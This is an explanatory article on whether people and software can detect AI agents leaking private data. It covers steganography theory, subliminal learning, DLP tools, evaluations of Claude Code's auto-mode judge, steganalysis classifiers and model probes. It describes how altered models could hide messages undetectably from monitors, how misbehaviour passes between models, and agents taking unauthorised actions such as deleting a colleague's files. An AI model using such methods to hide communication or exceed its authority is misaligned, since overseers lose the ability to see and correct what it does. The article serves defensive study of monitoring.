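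Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, also conclude that people can't reliably recognise AI-written news, but their evidence is weaker than its size suggests. They report 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, but about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the comparison probably rests on only about 50 judgements of human writing. They also say that each participant judged at least five texts, which is inconsistent with their total because it would require more than 5,000 judgements. Accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts and declined after about 30. They attribute the decline to fatigue.

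People who use language models a lot can do much better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five people who regularly used language models for writing or editing. These five people read 300 articles of fewer than 1,000 words, half written by AI, and received no training or feedback. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, even though the researchers had tried to disguise the origin of some of the AI articles.

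Four people who rarely or never used language models for writing judged 60 of the same articles. They flagged 56.7% of the AI-written articles and 51.7% of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing. Yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5, not far below the experienced users' 4.39.

The experienced users looked for words and sentence patterns they knew language models overuse. The others were suspicious of any rare or fancy word and of any neutral tone. They also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the opposite is true.

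The experienced users differed widely in how well they detected AI-written articles, which the majority vote hides. One caught almost all of them in the first three batches, but only 5 of 30 in a batch by a newer model and none of that model's articles written to sound human. A company that relied on that person alone would have had a very different result from the majority vote.

Earlier research also suggests that people can learn the skill. In *Real or Fake Text?* (2023), Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues used a game in which students saw a passage one sentence at a time and tried to spot where a language model had taken over from a human writer. They chose exactly the right sentence 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Students who had a detailed guide and earned course credit for good scores improved with practice, while those who had neither didn't.

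The models in these studies are now old, but AI writing still has recognisable features. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports that the latest language models can recognise AI prose about as well as specialised detectors. This does not show whether experienced people still can.

### Why that skill doesn't reveal a hidden message

Recognising AI writing helps a teacher check whether a student wrote an essay, but it doesn't help the partner in the same way, because she already knows that an AI wrote the report. Suppose her agent writes 1,000 reports and 10 of them carry hidden messages. If she treated AI writing as a warning sign and could recognise it perfectly, she would flag the 10 reports with hidden messages and all 990 without them. Only 1% of her flags would be correct, the same as if she had picked reports at random.

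*STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) makes the same point about software. Finding a hidden message may require telling apart two outputs of the same model, one with a message and one without. A detector that can tell a person's writing from a model's may not be able to do this.

Experience with AI writing could still help indirectly. Someone who knows how a particular agent usually writes may notice when its style changes, and odd capital letters would stand out. This knowledge can be specific to one model. One of Russell and colleagues' experienced users caught 96.7% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o with no false alarms, but caught 80% of those by Claude, which the person had never used, with a 30% false-alarm rate. A partner who has read her agent's reports for a year might therefore do better than a stranger. But if the agent had hidden messages in its reports from the start, she would have learned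 to consider the altered style normal. And if the carrier text matched the agent's ordinary style statistically, even remembering that style perfectly wouldn't help her.

### How the tests differ from reading reports at work

With only three readers in each detection test, one unusually good or bad reader could change the result a lot. Giving the same three people more texts would measure their skill more precisely, but it wouldn't show how much other people differ. Those differences can be large. Russell and colleagues' five experienced users caught between 59.3% and 97.3% of the AI-written articles. Meier and colleagues' readers worked in a research group that studies language models, so they were probably more familiar with AI writing than most office staff. That would make the 80% figure too high for an ordinary office.

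They probably also scored higher because they had been warned that some of the answers came from altered models and had a list of signs to look for. Participants in Li and colleagues' study didn't know what it was testing and seldom noticed when an agent misbehaved, though those agents did different things from the altered models.

Half the items in both detection tests were carrier texts. At work, a reviewer might read hundreds of reports without seeing one. If this rarity makes her more reluctant to flag a text, as it did with targets in the picture searches, she will miss a larger share of hidden messages than Meier and colleagues' readers did, but also wrongly flag a smaller share of ordinary texts.

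The effect of length is harder to predict. A long report gives a flawed model more chances to make a visible mistake, so a reader who sees nothing wrong in one paragraph might notice something by page 20. Meier and colleagues hid only four letters at a time and expect longer secrets to need longer texts, which might look suspicious. But a short secret fits in a small part of a 40-page report, and the reader may not be paying attention when she reaches it. In Dugan and colleagues' game, some passages switched to a different news article partway through. The researchers expected everyone to notice, but players averaged only 2.75 points out of 5 on those passages.

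Meier and colleagues tested readers on answers to mostly everyday requests, and Yan and Murawaki tested them on continuations of web text, so neither test covered business documents. A business report often follows a fixed style, which could make an unusual word easier to spot. But it also contains unusual but legitimate names, abbreviations and technical terms, which could cause more false alarms.

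The partner would also be reading for a different purpose, to check that the figures are right and that the client will be happy with the report. Meier and colleagues' readers treated an odd spelling as evidence because they had been told that altered models might write unnaturally. If the partner finds a stray capital letter, she will probably correct it and send the report.

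## Which hidden leaks are beyond any reader?

The partner can notice a stray capital letter. Many hidden leaks leave no such mark on the page, but some are easier to find than others. If the other client's fee is in a part of the file that the page doesn't display, ordinary software can find it. If the fee is encoded in the timing or size of a message, someone has to study the traffic instead of the text. If it is encoded only in the choice between equally natural wordings, there is a mathematical limit to how well any person or program can detect it.

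### Data in the file but not on the page

Besides old drafts, a file can contain characters that take up no space on the screen. According to Yan and colleagues' survey of 148 ways to hide messages in text, methods that rely on a document's format are fragile. Copying the text into another program, converting the document or rewriting its characters in a standard form can destroy the hidden message, even if nobody knew it was there. Statistical tests of spacing, punctuation and fonts can also reveal it.

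This makes undisplayed data the easiest kind of hidden leak for the consulting firm to deal with. A program can compare what the file stores with what the page displays, without interpreting the report or searching for a particular fee. Its programmers need to know the file format thoroughly, and some of what it finds will be legitimate. Persian, for example, needs an invisible character for correct spelling, so a program that removed every invisible character would damage some legitimate text.

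### When a message leaves and how large it is

In *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002), Hopper, Langford and von Ahn treat the time at which each part of a message is sent as part of the message. They point out that two people might be able to communicate secretly through the timing of their emails alone. An opponent might be able to catch them by analysing that timing.

The timing and size of an answer can reveal information even when nobody intends it. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack on encrypted conversations with chatbots. Encryption hides the words, but someone watching the network can still see how large each piece of an answer is and when it arrives. The researchers could often infer a conversation's topic from that pattern.

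A person who reviews only the content of messages can't see data hidden in their timing or size. To look for such a leak, the firm would need a record of when its agent sent each message and how large it was, and a good idea of what is normal. Normal behavior could be hard to establish, because an agent's timing varies for innocent reasons, such as a slow website or a long document.

### A limit on every detector

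*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) treats the job of Simmons's prison warden as a statistical problem. The warden sees a text and must decide whether it is ordinary or carries a hidden message. Each possibility makes some texts more likely than others, and the text gives the warden evidence only if the two sets of probabilities differ.

Cachin measures the difference with relative entropy, also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

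*D* = Σ *C*(*x*) ln(*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*))

Here *C*(*x*) is the probability that a cover text is *x*, *S*(*x*) is the probability that a carrier text is *x*, and the sum runs over all possible texts. The divergence is the average, over ordinary texts, of the logarithm of how many times likelier a text is as cover text than as carrier text. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Natural logarithms give the divergence in nats. Cachin uses base-2 logarithms, which give bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. He calls a hiding method perfectly secure if the divergence is zero.

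Suppose a clean agent signs half its reports "Kind regards" and the other half "Best regards". An altered agent signs 60% of its reports "Kind regards", and the reports are otherwise indistinguishable. The divergence is about 0.02 nats. The partner's best strategy is to flag every report signed "Kind regards". She will catch 60% of the altered agent's reports but also flag 50% of the clean agent's, so her hit rate will be only 10 percentage points higher than her false-alarm rate.

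The same reasoning applies to any reviewer. Every fixed rule for judging texts, however clever, amounts to a set of texts that the reviewer flags. Call this set *A*. The false-alarm rate *f* is the probability that a cover text is in *A*, and the hit rate *h* is the probability that a carrier text is in *A*:

- *f* = *C*(*A*)
- *h* = *S*(*A*)

Statisticians call the largest possible gap between these two probabilities, over every set that the reviewer could choose, the total variation distance, or *TV*. A reviewer achieves it by flagging exactly those texts that are likelier as carrier text than as cover text. No reviewer can therefore have a gap *h* − *f* larger than *TV*. Since the miss rate *m* is 1 − *h*, it follows that:

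*f* + *m* = 1 − (*h* − *f*) ≥ 1 − *TV*

Tossing a coin over doubtful texts doesn't help, because it only averages the results of several fixed rules.

The total variation distance is hard to calculate for long texts, but a standard result called Pinsker's inequality sets a ceiling on it:

*TV* ≤ √(*D*/2), with *D* in nats

If the divergence is 0.02, the ceiling is √0.01, or 0.1, so no reviewer's hit rate can exceed their false-alarm rate by more than 10 percentage points. In an experiment where half the texts carried messages, even the best possible reviewer would average at most 55% correct.

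If the divergence is zero, the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, and the reviewer does no better than guessing. Yan and Murawaki designed their method to reach zero divergence, and as expected, their readers were right only about half the time.

Better tools cannot get around this limit. Cachin explains that processing a text can never increase the divergence, so a word count, a summary or another AI's verdict contains no more evidence than the text itself. Tools can only help a reader use evidence already in the text that she would otherwise overlook.

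### The cost of avoiding false alarms

Pinsker's inequality limits the gap between hits and false alarms but doesn't take account of how many false alarms the reviewer can afford. Cachin's own inequality does:

*f* ln(*f*/*h*) + (1 − *f*) ln((1 − *f*)/*m*) ≤ *D*

Cachin considers a warden who must never accuse an innocent prisoner, so *f* = 0 and the inequality becomes *m* ≥ *e*^(−*D*). If the divergence is 0.02 nats, this warden misses at least 98% of the carrier texts. The table shows the highest hit rates the inequality allows for one message and for 50 independent messages from the same sender judged together.

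| False-alarm rate | Highest possible hit rate, one message | Highest possible hit rate, 50 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 63% |
| 5% | 11% | 71% |
| 20% | 29% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 96% |

If one report in 100 carried a hidden message and the partner tolerated false alarms on 5% of clean reports, at most about 2% of her flags would be correct, even if she were the best possible reader.

### Why 50 reports are better than one

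The hit rates for 50 messages are much higher because divergences add up when messages are independent, meaning that one tells you nothing about the next. Fifty messages with a divergence of 0.02 each have a total divergence of 1. Pinsker's ceiling on the gap between hits and false alarms rises from 10 points to √(1/2), or about 71 points. (This formula is slightly generous, so none of the gaps in the table is quite that large.)

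Even the best reader may not reach the ceiling. In the example of the two sign-offs, the partner's best plan is to flag the agent if at least 28 of its 50 reports end with "Kind regards". She would then catch an altered agent 77% of the time and wrongly accuse a clean one 24% of the time. That gap of 53 points is much larger than the 10 she could get from a single report, but well below the ceiling of 71.

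Cachin also applies Stein's lemma to a long series of messages. If the reviewer keeps the false-alarm rate fixed and uses the best statistical test, the miss rate eventually falls exponentially. At 0.02 nats per message, it would halve about every 35 messages.

As with the misspellings, pooling helps less if the agent seldom hides anything. A firm's reports are also not fully independent, since they may share clients, templates and figures. The partner has to know what to count, too. She could compare sign-offs if told to, but the same small divergence might instead be spread over thousands of minor habits of wording.

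If the divergence per message is zero, the total over 50 messages is also zero. The partner could read every report the agent had ever written and learn nothing about whether they carried hidden messages.

Whether the divergence is zero can depend on what the reader knows. Cachin allows for outside events known to everyone involved, such as the news or the local weather, because these affect what people normally write. If a client's factory flooded last week, a cheerful paragraph about its production would look normal to a program that had seen only earlier reports, but not to the partner, who knows about the flood. A carrier text is perfectly secure against her only if it matches what the agent would ordinarily write in those circumstances.

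### Readers with limited computing power

Cachin's limit holds for a reader with unlimited time and computing power. Hopper and colleagues proposed a weaker definition of security, which requires only that no practical amount of computation can reveal the message.

They describe it as a game. The warden may first examine as many samples of ordinary communication as he likes. He then gets access to a source that either hides messages or produces more ordinary communication, and has to say which. He may also choose the messages the source is supposed to hide. His "advantage" is again the gap between the hit rate (how often he says "hidden message" when there is one) and the false-alarm rate (how often he says it when there isn't).

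A method is secure by this definition if every warden with a realistic amount of computing time has a negligible advantage. An advantage is negligible if, as the secret key gets longer, it eventually becomes smaller than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length. The two distributions may differ, even by a lot, as long as no feasible calculation can tell them apart.

Hopper and colleagues proved that messages can be hidden from every efficient detection program if and only if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Cryptographers generally assume that these functions exist, and much of the encryption that protects ordinary communication depends on them. To detect messages hidden by the method in the proof, a program would have to break the cryptography that the method uses.

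The proof requires enough variety in the channel that, at each step, every possible next stretch of communication has a probability below one half. A free-form report can have plenty of variety, but a form with fixed wording may have none, which is why Lampson's strict bill format could limit a leak that nobody could see.

### Do real systems meet the conditions?

These proofs apply only under certain conditions, which real systems may not meet. The most important condition is that carrier text must match normal text. Cachin warns that a definition can be satisfied in a useless way. An encrypted message can look exactly like a string of random digits, so it would be perfectly hidden if the prisoners normally exchanged random digits, but no warden would let them do so.

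The method in the 2002 proof also needs a perfect source of normal messages, from which the sender can draw as many independent samples as needed. Hopper and colleagues call this the weakest point of their constructions. They note that if the source is a person, the samples may not be independent, and a real warden could exploit that. The later journal version, also called *Provably Secure Steganography*, proves that all secure steganography requires some ability to sample from normal communication.

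A person would struggle to write the same email 100 times without being influenced by earlier versions, but a language model can do it easily. If an agent already writes the firm's reports, the firm's normal reports are the model's own output. An AI agent could therefore more plausibly meet the condition that was hardest for Simmons's prisoners. Yan and colleagues compare six methods that they class as provably secure, and four of them leave the model's probabilities exactly as they were.

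However, most modern methods require both the sender and the receiver to have the same model and to see the probability it gives each possible next token. A stranger who plants instructions in an email would not normally have that access to the firm's agent, but it might be available to someone who tampered with the model or the software around it before the firm installed it. Other methods work through an ordinary online service or need the model only at the sender's end, but the survey describes them as underexplored.

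Under both definitions, the sender and receiver also share a secret key that the reader doesn't have. If the partner found the key, she could look for the message directly, and the proofs would no longer apply. The sender and receiver may not have to agree on a key beforehand, though. Hopper and colleagues say that a version of their method could use public-key encryption, in which the sender needs only a key that the receiver can publish.

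The last condition is that the software works as the proof assumes. Yan and colleagues list nine unsolved problems in their field, several of which concern the gap between theory and working systems. A hosted model may give slightly different probabilities each time it is given the same prompt. The receiver's software may also divide the text into tokens differently from the sender's. Both sides usually need the same prompt, and sharing a new one for each message requires another secure channel.

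Most of these faults would make the method less useful to a thief by garbling the message for its receiver, but they wouldn't help the partner detect the message. Others, such as abrupt endings, could help her.

Text can also hide less data than images, sound or video. Smuggling out a customer database would therefore be slow, but this limit does little to protect a single fee. A six-digit number contains only about 20 bits of information, as much as the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions.

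Researchers also disagree on which texts, models and detection tests to use, so their security claims are hard to compare. The proofs concern special software that controls how a model's words are chosen, so they don't show that a current model could hide a message equally well without it.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Information can also pass between AI models in data that looks unrelated to it, even when neither model was told to send a message. Alex Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They then removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, according to *You Didn't Have to Say it like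 that* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026).

A teacher model could also pass on harmful behaviour in this way. When researchers trained the teacher to misbehave, its student picked up some of the misbehaviour, even though they had removed numbers with negative associations.

Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that produced the numbers did no better than chance at identifying which ones went with a trait. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filtering had left in some meaningful references to the trait. The researchers acknowledged that this was possible but said they had found the effect without such references.

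Gisler and colleagues tested the effect on ordinary sentences, which are closer to a business report than lists of numbers are. Their teacher, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals. A language model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those with very high scores and no words connected with the animal. They trained a student on 10,000 of the paraphrases and compared it with a student whose teacher had no special preference.

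The dolphin-loving teacher raised its student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points, and the eagle-loving teacher raised its student's preference for eagles by 11.1 points. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points, and the effect for owls could have been due to chance. Even when the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased sentences that insulted dolphins, its student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

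A second language model checked the paraphrases for the two animals with strong effects and rejected only about 2% of those on unrelated subjects. The researchers also looked for telltale words and found that "wave" appeared five times in the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases and once in the neutral teacher's, but each use suited its sentence. No people checked the full set of paraphrases, so the experiment shows that automated filters missed the signal but leaves open whether a careful person would have noticed it.

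That distinction matters because people have found traces that a filter missed in a related effect called phantom transfer. A teacher model with a preference for something such as the United Kingdom answers everyday requests. A language model that knows the preference removes answers with even subtle signs of it, but the student still picks up the preference from the rest. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports that later investigation found people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered data.

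### How reliable is the effect?

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, June 2026) argued that the effect was a fragile by-product of one training method. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, saves computing power by training a small add-on while leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model.

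The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one test, a student of a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same standing instruction as in training, but in only 12.9% without it.

Feng and colleagues corrected part of this account in November. Nief and colleagues had trained add-ons of every size with the same learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the rate for each size, students with the smallest add-ons picked up the preference most strongly. After training on about 25,800 lists of numbers from a teacher model that favoured cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose whole model was trained. But with 500,000 lists, training the whole model also produced a strong preference.

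The same data can seem harmless in one test and have a large effect in another. If a company trains a student model on a sample of the data and sees no change, it can't conclude that the data is safe for every kind of training. Feng and colleagues gave their students the same standing instructions in training and testing, so their results don't overturn the finding that the effect can depend on those instructions.

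### Is subliminal learning beyond detection?

Cachin's theory helps to explain what inspection missed. If the cat-loving model's numbers had exactly the same distribution as an ordinary model's, a student would learn the same things from both on average. It learns different things, so the distributions must differ. The divergence may be tiny for one list, but it adds up over the thousands of lists the student trains on.

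Subliminal learning can therefore leave statistical evidence that a perfectly secure hidden message would not. Someone who had a copy of the teacher and correctly guessed its preference could measure whether that preference made the lists more probable. Asking a model to read the numbers and say what they mean is a different test, which can fail even when the statistical evidence is strong. The practical difficulty is knowing which of countless possible preferences to test for.

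The effect also differs from a deliberate leak. The teachers' output was not meant to carry a message, and there was no secret key. The experiments passed on preferences and general behaviour, not particular facts such as a client's fee. The receiver had to be a model trained on thousands of examples, and with number lists the effect is strongest when the teacher and the student start from the same model.

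If a client trained its own AI on thousands of the consulting firm's AI-written documents, it might give that AI a tendency that nobody at either company had noticed in the text. The client would not learn of the tendency by reading the firm's quarterly report.

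## How well do automated detectors do?

A program can read every message an agent sends without slowing down, so companies usually want software to do at least the first reading. Detectors can find different things depending on what they examine. Some search the text for known patterns, and others use a language model to judge whether the text discloses something private. To find hidden messages, classifiers look for statistical traces in the text, and probes examine the model that wrote it.

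### Rules that match known patterns

Data loss prevention (DLP) software scans outgoing emails, files and web traffic for known kinds of sensitive data. The simplest rules match a format. A rule for card numbers might look for 16 digits in a row and then check the last digit, which card issuers calculate from the others. Only one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes this check, so the rule ignores most serial and order numbers. Other rules compare outgoing text with a list of secrets or with passages from confidential documents.

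These rules are fast and consistent, and they work best on passwords and card numbers, which agents already protect fairly well. They do much worse on personal preferences and passing remarks, which have no fixed format. The consulting firm could put its other client's fee on a list, but if the fee is $12,000, the rule will flag every report that mentions that sum for any reason, and it will miss a paraphrase.

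Many of the controls built into agents don't check content. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the plain-language security rules that developers write for Claude Code with the tool's permission settings. The settings can block a command, a file location or a web domain, but none can enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", because that depends on what the file contains.

DLP software also has to be able to read the text. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent on a research supercomputer constantly sends material to the company that hosts its language model, over an encrypted connection that the network has to allow. If an attacker takes control of the agent and puts private data into those requests, a scanner on the network can't read them. Even if it could, the requests would be hard to tell from normal work.

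The researchers' own system monitors the agent's actions instead, recording which files it opens, which addresses it contacts and how much data it sends, and comparing these with limits set for the task. The limits alone detected 75% of the test attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100%, with no false alarms on the harmless jobs tested. But the test covered only four kinds of attack, all built by the researchers, so it provides little evidence about attacks they didn't think of. At the consulting firm, a system like this could reveal that the agent had opened one client's folder while writing a report for another, however the report was worded.

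### Language models that judge a text

A language model can recognise a paraphrase and take the recipient into account if it is given the right information. In the group-chat study, GPT-4o had a profile of the person it was protecting and caught about 84% of the leaking messages. The reviewer that Goel and Gurevych tested had no description of the task and deleted much that the recipient needed.

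The best-documented judge in commercial use is Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's actions, including attempts to send data out. In the version Anthropic first described, a language model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block, it checks the action again, reasoning in writing before it gives a final verdict. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' real work, the quick check wrongly flagged 8.5%, and the second check reduced this to 0.4%. However, the second check also raised the miss rate on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out from 1.8% to 5.7%.

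This judge receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the judge into approving something, and the reading material because it might contain planted instructions. The judge was also more accurate without them. The missing material matters for content review, though. The judge could read the consulting firm's report before it went out but not its source folders, so it would be no better than the partner at telling whose fee a number was.

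### An independent test of auto mode

In April 2026, Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent evaluation of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests for routine technical jobs, such as cleaning up old files, in which the goal was clear but the limits were not. They compared 253 of the agent's actions with an answer key listing what the user had authorised.

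Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised actions (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because the product exempted some routine kinds of action from checking, so more than a third of all actions never reached the judge. But the judge also did badly on the 160 actions it checked. It blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones, which is about what guessing would produce.

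Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous requests and say their result doesn't contradict the much lower miss rate Anthropic reported for real work. It is also compatible with Anthropic's experiment with testers, where auto mode caught 89% of plainly dangerous commands. The jobs in Ji and colleagues' test mostly involved deleting or restarting things, so it doesn't measure how often auto mode catches data leaks.

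Auto mode has changed since then. Anthropic commissioned Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack it with artificial cases, some involving data theft. After Anthropic strengthened the judge, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The judge also improved on attacks that Apollo had kept secret from Anthropic, which suggests that it had not just learned particular examples. Anthropic also added sending code or secrets outside the organisation to the actions that the judge should never approve. More people now depend on auto mode, which by 12 November was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

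Later in November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues gave the same 128 requests to a newer version of Claude Code, and to OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The judges missed 54% of unauthorised actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The Claude Code figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 actions. The judge missed 13 of them at first, then 10 and 16 when the researchers resubmitted the same actions in two later experiments.

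The researchers also found that the judges did so badly because they hadn't been told the rules. Of the 143 unauthorised actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files from an experiment, and the agent set out to delete a colleague's files as well. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, but nobody had told the agent or the judge. When the researchers added a sentence to each request saying what the agent could touch, the judges missed between 8% and 26% of the same actions, and wrongly blocked only 2% or 3% of the authorised ones.

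Other remedies did less. Stronger models didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 missed only 1 of the 24 actions, but it had refused every request for a second look, and the product treats a refusal as a block. On 224 harmless actions from another set of tasks, its false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Giving the judges more facts, such as who owned each file, didn't reduce misses overall until they also had the rule. In a separate comparison of nine models, stating the rule cut the miss rate from 58% to 9%, and adding the facts then cut it to 1%.

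A judge that reads the consulting firm's reports would probably need the same help. Knowing that a figure is another client's fee helps only if someone has also told the judge that clients may not see each other's fees.

### Classifiers trained to find hidden messages

If a message is hidden in the choice of words, a judge that reads for meaning will find an innocent sentence. Steganalysis classifiers look for statistical traces instead. Developers train them on labeled texts with and without hidden messages. The trained classifier scores each text and flags any that score above a chosen threshold, without needing to recover the message.

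Yan and colleagues' August 2026 survey covers 60 of these methods. Earlier ones learned which words usually follow each other, or looked for unusual short phrases. Later ones mostly build on BERT, a Google language model from the late 2010s already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Only five can use today's large language models. One gives ChatGPT up to 32 labelled examples and asks it to classify a new sentence.

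Researchers tested 46 of the methods on tweets, 43 on film reviews and 31 on news articles, with many methods tested on more than one. Yan and colleagues point out that these collections don't reflect how people produce and use text now. Researchers also usually take sentences written by people as the cover texts, then make the carrier texts by having a language model continue the openings of those sentences. A classifier can therefore score well just by recognising machine writing, but that ability doesn't help a company whose agent writes all the reports.

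*STEGOGUARD-LM*, from November 2026, makes a fairer comparison. Its researchers had two language models write short answers on ten topics, and made versions of those answers with hidden messages. Their detector combined 17 measurements, most of them based on the probabilities that two other language models assigned to the wording. It also had a simple scanner for invisible characters. The researchers always tested the detector on a topic they had left out of its training.

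AUROC, a standard score, is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen carrier text a higher score than a randomly chosen clean text. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The table shows the AUROC results for 104 answers, each in a clean version and three versions with a hidden message.

| What the answer carried | AUROC | Flagged at a strict threshold | Flagged at a looser threshold |
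|---|---|---|---|
| A long message in the wording | 0.99 | 51 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| A message of one to four bits in the wording | 0.73 | 1 of 104 | At least 72 of 104 |
| Invisible characters | 1.00 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Nothing | – | 1 of 104 | 35 of 104 |

The detector did much better when more data was hidden. The long messages held about one bit per token, and the detector almost always scored those texts above clean ones. At the strict threshold it still missed half of them, because a few clean answers also scored high and the threshold had to be above nearly all of those. When only a few bits were hidden, the strict detector flagged one carrier text and one clean text, so a flag did not help identify which texts held hidden data.

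A single overall score can hide such a difference. The detector scored 0.89 across all three kinds of message on F1, a common measure that combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct. But a program that flagged every text would have scored 0.86, because three-quarters of the texts in the test carried a message.

### Longer texts and unfamiliar ones

A longer text can make a hidden message easier or harder to find, depending on whether the message grows with the text. Suppose a detector gives each word a suspicion score and adds up the scores. Ordinary variation in wording makes the total fluctuate by an amount proportional to √*n*, where *n* is the number of words. The detector's sensitivity, *d′*, is the evidence from the message divided by the size of this fluctuation. If a fixed share of the words carries the message, the evidence grows in proportion to *n*, so *d′*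 grows in proportion to √*n*. If the message affects only a fixed number of words, the evidence stays the same, so *d′* shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*.

An AUROC of 0.73 corresponds to a *d′* of about 0.85 if the scores follow bell curves. If the text were four times as long and the message grew with it, *d′* would double and the AUROC would rise to about 0.88. If the message stayed the same size, as with a single fee in a 40-page report, *d′* would halve and the AUROC would fall to about 0.62.

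*STEGOGUARD-LM* notes that classifiers are also known to lose accuracy when the text they check differs from the text they learned from. Its detector worked on new topics, but the training and test text came from the same two models and used the same hiding methods. The test therefore can't show how well the detector would do with a different agent or an unforeseen method. Training a separate classifier for each way of hiding a message in the wording raised the AUROC only slightly, to 0.997 for long messages and 0.74 for short ones. The main problem with short messages therefore seems to be how little evidence the text contains.

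When a hiding method leaves the statistics of the text unchanged, trained classifiers do no better than guessing. Yan and Murawaki tested detectors based on BERT and the related model RoBERTa on text made with their statistically matched method, and the detectors scored around 50%. Three older classifiers had error rates close to 50% in *STEAD* (2026), whose method was also designed to match a model's normal output.

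These results match the theoretical limit on detection, but they are weak evidence by themselves, since a bad classifier would also score 50%. The proofs are the reason to expect a better classifier to fail too, as long as the software meets their assumptions. A vendor's claim to detect 99% of hidden messages therefore means little unless the vendor says which hiding methods it tested.

### Probes that look inside the model

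As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. A probe is a small program used to predict something from these numbers. A linear probe bases its prediction on a weighted sum of them. If a probe can predict a secret from the activations, the model contains information about that secret, whether or not it shows in the text.

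In *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Westphal, Navaie and Rosas altered models so that their answers hid a four-letter secret contained in the user's request. They then trained linear probes to identify the secret from the models' later layers. The probes were up to 33% more accurate on the altered models than on the originals. The difference remained in a control setting where nobody could have recovered the secret from the text.

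The researchers turned to probes because comparing texts has a weakness when an attacker has trained a model further to hide data. Companies often train models further for legitimate reasons, such as teaching them a house style, and this also changes the statistics of their output. Westphal and colleagues proved that an altered model can hide a large amount of data while its output changes no more than it would after ordinary further training. The text still contains evidence of a change, but a reviewer who sees it can't tell whether it came from an attacker or from the house style.

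A probe needs the model's activations, which exist only on the computer that runs the model. The plain-language summary of *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* therefore describes a defender with full access to the model, such as a bank or hospital that runs a downloaded copy on its own servers. A firm that uses a model through an online service normally receives only the text. The service's operator could run a probe, but the firm would have to trust the operator to do so.

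Even with full access, the gain in reading a secret was at most 33%, and this figure doesn't measure how often a company would catch altered models or wrongly accuse clean ones. The researchers also knew what the secrets were and where they appeared in the request, whereas a company would have to plant its own test secrets and hope they triggered the hidden behaviour. *STEGOGUARD-LM* cites other work in which Westphal and colleagues evaded probes of this general kind and studied when detection could be restored.

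### Ten leaks in a million messages

Suppose a company's agents send a million messages a day, and 10 of them leak private data. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would catch 9 of the 10. It would also flag about 10,000 messages that leak nothing, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real.

Reading each day's 10,000 alarms would take 58 reviewers a full working day at the speed of the volunteers who judged legal documents in 2008. Each reviewer would see a real leak about once every six or seven days. People in the picture searches became most reluctant to report anything under these conditions. If the reviewers recognised 60% of the real leaks they read, about the average for the people who read the Enron emails, the company would stop 5.4 of the 10 leaks, even though the detector catches 9.

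The next table applies the same example of a million messages and 10 leaks to some of the detectors above. Their developers tested them on different material, and a coding agent's actions are not emails, so the numbers show only how much the false-alarm rate matters.

| Detector | Leaks caught, of 10 | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
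| Auto mode's quick check | 9.8 | 85,000 | 1 in 8,700 |
| Auto mode's quick check and second look | 9.4 | 4,000 | 1 in 425 |
| *STEGOGUARD-LM* (strict), long messages | 4.9 | 9,600 | 1 in 2,000 |
| *STEGOGUARD-LM* (strict), short messages | 0.1 | 9,600 | 1 in 100,000 |

The last row is no better than picking messages at random.

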